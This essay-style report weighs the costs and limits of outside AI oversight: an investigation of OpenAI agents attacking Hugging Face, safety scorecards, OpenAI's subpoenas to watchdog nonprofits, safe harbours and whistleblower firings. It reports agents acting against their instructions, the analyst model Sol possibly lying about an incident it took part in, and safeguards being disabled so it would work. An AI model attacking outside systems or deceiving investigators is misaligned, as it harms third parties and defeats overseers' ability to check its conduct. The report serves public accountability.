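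Sol might also have lied. Copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the team was investigating the incident with a model that had taken part in it. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have detected them. Nearly all the other agents were copies of an internal research model, which the team could not question because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

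A second model with different training would at least have made different mistakes. Using a competitor's model might have required sending OpenAI's secrets to the competitor's servers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could have worked on OpenAI's own machines, though it might have been less capable. If cost rises in proportion to the number of transcripts, rereading a tenth of them with a similarly priced model would have added about $40,000 to the bill, a modest increase. The investigators could then have looked more closely wherever the two models disagreed widely.

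There is still a strong practical case for using AI. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. The weakness is the reliance on a single supplier. OpenAI provided the evidence, the computing power and Sol, the model that analyzed the evidence. OpenAI also had to switch off some of Sol's safeguards against hacking before the model would do the work.

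### Was it independent?

Some readers thought these terms ruled out real independence. In comments on the forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". OpenAI could redact it, and if it disliked the findings, it could refuse access next time or stop supplying credits. This reader thought OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny, but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms. The reader proposed access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, with a law to compel companies that would not agree.

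Others in the same discussion were more favourable. One pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return when its evidence proved insufficient, and another said the report was much better than having only the company's account. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent", and noted that OpenAI had handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and made staff available during a busy period.

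The investigators' praise is weak evidence because they wrote that they need to stay on good terms with companies. OpenAI's handling of the transcripts is better evidence, because the company helped show that its first selection was inadequate and then replaced it. But the critics are right about the larger point. Although the team was free to choose its methods and reach its own answers, OpenAI had approved the questions, and no rule requires OpenAI or any other developer to invite outside investigators after the next incident.

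Earlier work on OpenAI's models had tighter terms. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether criminals could make it more dangerous. METR reviewed the methods used in those tests and described its review in an October 2025 post (METR, 2025). A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the post to OpenAI for review and approval. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had agreed by August 2026 that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work and tell readers about important redactions.

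The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 followed a different procedure that took longer. METR studied the companies' internal models in February and March, continued a survey of 349 technical workers into April, wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and published the public report on May 19. According to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed after the private reports were written, but none had editorial control. METR therefore had to agree with four competitors on what it could disclose before publishing, which added to the cost of the report without producing new findings.

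Evaluators with more access may still be unable to publish everything they see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (2026), Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but kept the right to redact information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

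METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the following month and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, and it is likely to apply more often as evaluators see more. When such evidence is withheld, the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgment, whereas the Hugging Face report let readers examine much of the evidence themselves.

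*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues that an outside verdict is hard to assess without its evidence, because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Published evidence lets other scientists reach their own conclusions and lets developers learn from each other's practices. It also exposes evaluators to criticism, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time will always leave gaps. The Hugging Face report, for example, described its methods but omitted the team's code and its instructions to its AI analysts.

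### What a full investigation would take

METR made its case for deeper investigations shortly before it began work at OpenAI. It wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy their instructions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would look for the root cause in the agent's training or the conditions it ran under, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

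The investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigation would include ablation tests, in which the developer retrains a model without part of its training data and checks whether its behaviour changes. At OpenAI, the team had the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. It could not run the main model, and training was outside the agreed scope.

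The August figures give a rough idea of the cost. The team used about $67,000 in credits for each day on site. At that rate, a month of 20 working days would cost $1.3 million in computing, and three months would cost $4 million. The true figure could be lower, because a team has to make its first pass through the transcripts only once. It could also be much higher, because retraining a large model for an ablation test costs far more than using a finished model to read transcripts. Free API credits would not cover retraining, so the developer would have to do it on computers it would otherwise use for its next product.

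The *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Most were probably much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but if each investigation used the same $400,000 in credits, the total would be $17.6 million, more than the $15 million that METR hoped to spend on all its work in 2026. METR asks for deep investigations of only the most serious cases, but the companies would be the first to judge which cases were serious, since they would keep the records.

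## AI Lab Watch and other public scorecards

Someone can write a scorecard without the invitation and roughly $400,000 in free computing that the investigators at OpenAI needed. On April 30, 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who had been writing about AI companies' safety policies, launched a website called AI Lab Watch. It listed actions that companies should take to reduce extreme risks and scored each company on how many it was taking. The project was unincorporated and unfunded, and Stein-Perlman did the work alone apart from some help with programming.

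### How AI Lab Watch built its scores

A year later he replaced the whole thing. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, explained that he had redone the content from scratch. An archived copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) from that July covers seven companies in seven categories. He scored companies on specific criteria using public information, then weighted the criteria and categories by their current importance for safety and by how much they revealed about a company. These are the results for the top three companies:

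| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preparing for models that scheme | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Supporting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
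| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta scored 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3%, and DeepSeek 1%.

Each total is a weighted sum of the category scores. Anthropic's 44% for testing, which has a weight of 27%, adds 11.9 points, and its 68% for research adds 9.5. The other five categories have 59% of the weight but add only 6 points.

Stein-Perlman called the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls". The weights have little effect on the ranking. With equal weights, the top three would stay in the same order, scoring 26%, 20% and 15%. Google DeepMind's biggest lead over Anthropic was in planning, which would have to count for about 39% of the total, instead of 6%, for the two to tie.

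A company's score depends heavily on what the scorecard measures. Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch around the risk of existential catastrophe, so it gave no weight to harms that chatbots already cause. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies on eight promises they had made in 2023, and OpenAI came first with 83%. A company that keeps most of its promises may still do very little of what a worried outsider thinks it should.

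Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

### What happened when the author stopped

AI Lab Watch has been inactive since the autumn of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) dates its last update to September 15, 2025, and Reletter's newsletter listing, *AI Lab Watch*, shows the final issue in the same month. Stein-Perlman's forum profile now lists the site as previous work and describes his current work as research on priorities for philanthropy, but gives no reason for the change.

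The closest thing to a public explanation is a second-hand account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. It reported that Stein-Perlman was not accepting funding because he was unsure whether AI Lab Watch was the best thing for him to work on, and so could not be confident of continuing it. Mowshowitz rated the project's need for money as low. A donor who wanted the site to survive would have needed to find someone else willing to do the work. Stein-Perlman had asked for an institutional home for the site when he launched it.

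The end of the site also affected other people's work. His companion website, AI Safety Claims, which was last updated on September 1, 2025, examined whether companies' own tests supported their conclusions about dangerous capabilities. In *I made a new safety scorecard* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he described it as nearly the only such analysis he knew of. The Future of Life Institute had been using AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research in its own Index, and had to add the later research itself for the 2026 edition. The record was a public good that the Institute had used without paying, but the Institute had no claim on the maintainer's time.

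SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, kept going after a comparable change. Mowshowitz wrote that Siméon Campos was stepping down as its leader to start a company, and listed Henry Papadatos as the new leader. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. An organisation costs more to run than a website, and part of the extra money pays for having someone to take over when the leader leaves.

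### Scorecards run by organisations

Stein-Perlman had expected a better-known scorecard to appear. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he wrote that a version designed to attract attention would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts to do the scoring, and criteria less focused on existential risk. The first AI Safety Index closely fits this description. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, published it in December 2024.

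The Index's fourth and latest edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Future of Life Institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades, and kept each expert's grades confidential.

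Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Even if all seven experts graded every domain, raising about three of their grades by one step would have closed that gap.

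Two of the indicators measure a company's attitude to campaigners as much as its safety. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company that disagrees with the statement will lose marks however careful it is. But these are only two of ten indicators in one domain, so they can't explain the large gaps between companies.

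SaferAI covers less ground in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written by six current or former SaferAI staff, assesses the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can dispute any single judgment, which they cannot do with the Index's confidential grades. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

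Little is public about what these scorecards cost, but it can be roughly estimated. SaferAI's study required 780 separate judgments. If each took an hour and an eight-hour day cost $1,500, the scoring would cost about $146,000, or $12,000 per company. Stein-Perlman said at the launch that he was spending most of his time on AI Lab Watch. A full year of 220 days at the same rate would cost $330,000, or about $47,000 for each of the seven companies he later scored. Brundage and colleagues put even the simplest private audit at $300,000 or more for one company.

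The Index also relies on donated work. Its experts volunteered, and SaferAI shared the evidence behind its own ratings with the institute. A budget for the Index would therefore understate the effort involved, and the contributors can stop donating their work.

### What public documents leave out

Scorecards are cheap because they leave out nearly everything that makes an audit expensive. The organizations that produce them don't negotiate access, run few or no tests of their own, and have no company secrets to protect, so they depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a careless company from one that is merely secretive.

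Security is an example of how far this can distort a score. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the Index instead covers how they assess security risks. When AI Lab Watch launched, readers objected that Google had far more experience protecting valuable data than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the security scores did not reflect this. Stein-Perlman had the same impression of Google but said he could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture the difference.

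A promise by OpenAI shows the difference between recording a claim and verifying it. In July 2023 the company said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. A reader of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* called this a huge commitment that the scorecard had ignored. Stein-Perlman replied that the 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and might be quite little by 2027. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

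A careful scorecard can record the promise, its date, its exact wording and the warning about growth, but not whether the team got the computing power. Checking that would require knowing how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and seeing the internal logs of which teams used it afterwards. An auditor with private access could ask for those logs. The team's published research doesn't settle the question, because good papers can come from modest computing power. After OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, a scorecard could mark the company down, but it still could not show whether OpenAI had been keeping its promise until then.

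Readers may also overestimate what a grade shows. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

### Do companies respond?

The Index is meant to create reputational pressure. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or dealings with regulators. That is plausible for frontier developers, which compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety.

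Companies' clearest documented response has been to answer the survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time and that their answers gave the public information not available elsewhere. Five companies also answered in 2026, though xAI dropped out. Filling in a questionnaire is about the easiest response a company can make, and it earns credit in the Index.

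Meta's improvement is harder to interpret. It received an F in the first edition, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, then a D in the winter of 2025 and a D+ in 2026, after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so Meta may have been responding to those deadlines rather than to its grades. The Index had also changed in the meantime, from 42 indicators to 37.

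Other evidence suggests that scorecards have limited influence. Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, four received lower grades the second time, three received the same grade and only Meta improved. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Scorecards may have slowed the retreat, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without scrutiny, but they did not prevent it. Some companies can also ignore criticism. A week after Stein-Perlman published a post calling xAI's new safety framework "dreadful", xAI had not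 replied, according to his note in Reletter's listing.

A more basic objection is that scorecards reward companies for publishing documents rather than for being careful. SaferAI's study gives this objection some support. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion would score 51%, which they offer as proof that higher scores are achievable. It also means that a company could overtake Anthropic's 34% by rewriting one document, without changing anything its engineers do. The study lists among its limitations that it assesses whether commitments exist, not how good they are, and that commitments may not reflect practice.

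Openness can even count against a company, because a company that makes no promises can't break any. Stein-Perlman compiled a page of incidents in which companies had broken promises or misled people, and he warned in *New page: Integrity* (2024) that xAI's short entry did not mean xAI was trustworthy. He gave up on ranking the companies' integrity because he had little confidence in his overall judgments.

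He nevertheless defended rewarding companies for announcements. In *AI companies' commitments* (2024), he argued that a company that identifies a good practice should announce and demonstrate it, because this draws attention to the practice and makes the company more likely to follow through. Outsiders can also hold a company to what it has published. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, tracks whether companies keep such promises.

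The law has begun to strengthen his argument. Under California's SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues explain, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. This makes specific commitments more meaningful but also riskier to publish. A company might gain a few points from SaferAI by replacing "may consider pausing" with "will pause", but its lawyers would see a new risk of fines. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI examined still use the vaguer wording.

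## OpenAI's subpoenas to the Midas Project and other critics

Watchdogs that work from public documents avoid most of an auditor's costs, but they can still face legal bills. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, learned this in August 2025. The group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. According to its website, it began in early 2024, is funded by public donations, and relies mostly on unpaid volunteers for its campaigns.

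Much of the Midas Project's work is comparing what AI companies do with what they promised. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen technology organisations pledged to adopt policies for testing whether their models cross dangerous "red lines", and the group's Seoul Tracker records each one's progress. In June 2025 the group and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report compiling press coverage and insiders' accounts of OpenAI's leadership, governance and safety culture. The Tech Oversight Project's announcement, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring would weaken its legal obligations. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and wanted to become a more conventional business, which required the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware.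 More than 10,000 people signed a Midas Project letter asking the company to explain the plan.

### What OpenAI asked for

On August 19, 2025, a man knocked on Johnston's door with legal papers. Johnston was away and received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one addressed to him and one to the Midas Project. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a US federal lawsuit, either side can send one to people outside the case who may hold relevant evidence, and a lawyer can issue it without a judge's approval. If the recipient objects, the sender has to ask a court to enforce it. The federal rule, quoted in a 2026 decision on FindLaw, requires courts to cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an "undue burden".

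Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the rival developer xAI, had brought the lawsuit to stop OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had funded the Midas Project. Field reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) that the company also demanded details of every other donor, including when and how much they gave, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Those included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. A watchdog that has to hand over such conversations will struggle to find new sources.

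OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it by mid-October, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, California's AI transparency law. A sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. OpenAI asked Calvin for all his private communications about SB 53, and reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills.

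### Evidence-gathering or intimidation?

OpenAI described the subpoenas as an ordinary way to collect evidence. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. He wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI, as Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Kwon said the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary asked whether the groups' funders held shares in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

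OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was recruiting allies. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the company and, according to court filings, had approached Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about financing a takeover, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed up (Fortune, 2026). He had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. The evidence about the smaller groups was much weaker. OpenAI suspected one of them partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners said they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

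Encode and the Midas Project both denied receiving any money from Musk, and their leaders said OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk. He suspected OpenAI wanted to learn who its opponents were, or to bury them in paperwork while the attorneys general decided, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Some OpenAI employees were uneasy too. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", but added that Musk really was out to get the company.

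The timing fits both accounts, because Musk's lawsuit and the nonprofits' campaigns concerned the same restructuring. The breadth of the requests is harder for OpenAI to explain. It could have learned whether Musk was funding a group from a list of donors, but it also requested correspondence about a state law. The San Francisco Foundation, a charitable funder that also received a subpoena, said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. But the Tech Oversight Project, which co-published *The OpenAI Files*, had not reported receiving a subpoena by October 2025. If OpenAI had simply been punishing the people behind that report, it would probably have subpoenaed the Project too.

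### What the court decided

The court was sceptical of OpenAI's wider search for evidence. It had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempts to acquire the company, but in August 2025 a judge said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" (pretrial evidence collection) that OpenAI was pursuing. On August 29, a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery into Musk's offer and any part Meta had played in it would have to wait, as Koenig reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena on October 2, after that order.

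Encode replied that it would not hand over anything because Musk did not fund it, and by October 10 it had heard nothing more. Johnston's lawyer told him the requests were unreasonable, and he also did not produce everything OpenAI wanted. OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month.

Musk's case went to trial on April 27, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Before the trial, Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* explained that the jury would decide whether OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had lied about keeping the company a nonprofit when Musk donated $38 million. The verdict could not settle whether OpenAI had asked the nonprofits for too much. No court appears to have ruled on that question, so the next watchdog to receive such a subpoena will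 have no clear precedent to rely on. OpenAI probably has little further use for the documents it subpoenaed, since the parties to a lawsuit normally finish collecting evidence before the trial.

### What it cost the recipients

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the nonprofits would face large legal bills whether they complied with the subpoenas or fought them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A bill of $30,000 would have consumed at least 40% of the Midas Project's annual income. The expense was trivial for OpenAI, which was seeking a valuation of up to $500 billion. Its subpoenas to Encode and the Midas Project were nearly identical, so each additional one must have cost it very little.

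The groups also lost time, since a watchdog with one employee can't monitor companies while that employee is meeting with a lawyer. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that attention had shifted from the restructuring to the subpoenas.

After the subpoenas arrived, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston suggests in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that making a group uninsurable is another way to constrain what it says.

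### Why a watchdog needs insurance

The most important insurance for a publisher of criticism is usually called media liability insurance. If a company sues over something the policyholder has published, the insurer typically pays for lawyers and, up to a limit, any damages. The most obvious risk is a defamation claim, which alleges that a false statement harmed someone's reputation. Even a watchdog that has its facts right needs a lawyer to defend it in court, and in the United States each side usually pays its own legal fees, whoever wins.

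Suppose each report carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend. The average cost is then $10,000 per report, and an insurer could cover the risk for somewhat more than that. The premium would be expensive for a group the size of the Midas Project, but a donor might pay it. Without insurance, a single lawsuit could close the group. If it published ten reports a year, it would have an 18% chance of being sued within one year and 45% within three.

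An uninsured watchdog can reduce this risk by leaving out whatever is most likely to provoke a lawsuit. It can safely say that AI companies should be more open, but accusing a particular company of breaking the law is much riskier. In February 2026, for example, one watchdog alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its latest coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Specific accusations are also the most useful to regulators, who can investigate them, but readers never see the ones a cautious group cuts before publishing.

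Johnston's account is the only public evidence of the refusals, and it doesn't prove that the subpoenas caused all of them. He applied only after he became involved in the dispute, when any insurer would be wary. Some insurers might have refused anyway, because the organisation is tiny and makes serious accusations against rich companies. A new watchdog would do better to buy cover before it publishes anything controversial, though it will probably have little money then.

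Watchdogs could insure one another through a shared legal fund, but it would need a wealthy donor or large reserves because one company can target several groups at once. If twenty groups each had a 5% chance a year of a $200,000 legal bill, they would average one bill a year between them, which $10,000 a year from each group would cover. If a company took on seven groups at once, as OpenAI did, the bills could total $1.4 million, or seven years' worth of contributions.

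### Broken terms, banned accounts and lawsuits

Researchers who test models face further legal risks, since their tests often break a company's terms of service. A researcher who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack looks much like a criminal making the same request, and the software that enforces the rules may ban both. A banned researcher loses the subscription and also the ability to repeat the test on later versions to see whether they are safer. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of suspension or legal reprisal can deter good-faith researchers from testing models or publishing what they find.

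A company can also use its terms of service against a critic in court. Grimmelmann compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised his social network, X. In 2023, X sued one of these nonprofits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hate speech on the site. X claimed, among other things, that the center had broken the site's terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed.

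The sums at stake for an auditor working under contract can be far larger than its fee. If a critical report on a company worth $500 billion caused its shares to fall by 1%, investors would lose $5 billion, which is 10,000 times a fee of $500,000. If the company sued, a court might well reject the claim, but the auditor would still have to defend itself. The legal risk pushes auditors towards leniency, because a company is much more likely to sue over a harsh report than a lenient one.

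### Safe harbours and anti-SLAPP laws

The judge who dismissed X's case relied partly on California's law against "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (SLAPPs), which are lawsuits meant to silence critics. In California, a defendant sued for speaking on a public issue can ask the court to throw out the claim early. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has a realistic chance of success, and a defendant who wins the motion can usually recover legal fees. Many other states have similar laws, but the protection varies, and federal judges disagree about how much of it applies in their courts.

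A safe harbour would protect the testing as well as the report. The version Brundage and colleagues propose covers good-faith testing under rules disclosed in advance. Researchers would be protected from both lawsuits and account bans if they reported problems responsibly, did not take or misuse sensitive information, and obeyed other laws. They need both protections because a promise not to sue is little use to a researcher who has lost access to the model.

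Without waiting for legislation, developers could publish permission to test, provide a channel for reporting problems and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who find security flaws. This would cost very little compared with the $400,000 in free computing that OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. But a company can change a voluntary promise, perhaps just after an embarrassing finding.

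The main objection to broad immunity is that it could leave nobody liable. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a model's safeguards and criminals then use the model to cause $100 million in damage. If the law protects both auditors who act in good faith and developers who pass an audit, the victims have nobody to claim compensation from. Some people have proposed a liability shield for developers who submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

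The law could avoid the gap by stopping developers from suing auditors over honest critical findings, while letting injured members of the public sue auditors who carelessly approved a system. That would reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient, though they might then raise too many alarms to protect themselves.

Under the proposal, a court could decide after the fact whether a researcher had met the conditions. A large audit firm can pay lawyers to argue that it did, but a group with $75,000 a year may not be able to afford to. Simple conditions would help small groups most, because they leave less to argue about.

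Safe harbours for testing would not have helped Johnston, because his work had been compiling documents and interviewing people. A typical anti-SLAPP motion would not have helped either, because nobody had sued him. Grimmelmann suggested a more direct remedy: OpenAI could offer to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. At $30,000 each, the fees for seven groups would have totalled $210,000. Paying that would not discourage a company of OpenAI's size from sending subpoenas, but it would have spared the Midas Project a bill it could not afford.

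## Employees who report safety problems

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that slower testing would delay releases. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats that cites The New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The warning cost the public nothing, while the outside investigation after the attack used about $400,000 in computing.

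Whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger they learned about through their work, are a cheap source of information. Brundage and colleagues point out that many safety details are confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. An outside evaluator has to pay for that access and expertise, but an employee who works on those details every day already has both. Somebody still has to check the report, but an investigator who knows where to look can finish much sooner.

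An employee who reports a safety problem bears nearly all the cost of doing so. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $2 million in shares if she were fired, and she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that her employer would fire her for reporting a problem. Her expected loss from reporting is $500,000, before any lost salary or legal fees. She may also struggle to find similar work, because only a few companies build frontier models and their staff know one another. If her report prevents a disaster, she benefits only as much as everyone else does.

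### OpenAI's departure agreements

Until May 2024, when Vox revealed the practice, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so the public couldn't know why former employees weren't speaking out.

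Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. The New York Times put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch put it at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Kokotajlo said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He had no particular scandal to expose when he refused. He was giving up the money to keep the right to criticise OpenAI later, and the value of that right is hard to estimate.

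OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise unless it was mutual. It also removed the promise from its standard departure papers. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity and still speak.

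If Altman was right that OpenAI had never carried out the threat, silencing people this way had cost the company almost nothing. Ending the practice required press coverage, which depended on somebody first taking the risk of talking to a reporter. Other pressures remain. An employee who is fired still normally loses unvested shares, and confidentiality agreements still apply after the job ends.

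In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

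### The firings of October 2026

The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a claim of retaliation. The company fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

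Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

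Someone leaking secrets might use disappearing messages, but so might a careful person discussing a sensitive subject. Once the messages are deleted, so is the evidence that could show which happened. OpenAI has not published its findings, and Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

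Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees will probably be more careful around evaluators. METR's team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers for the Hugging Face report, and evaluators learn little from such interviews if people are afraid to be frank. The three researchers wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and gave it until November 13 to answer their questions.

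### What the law protects

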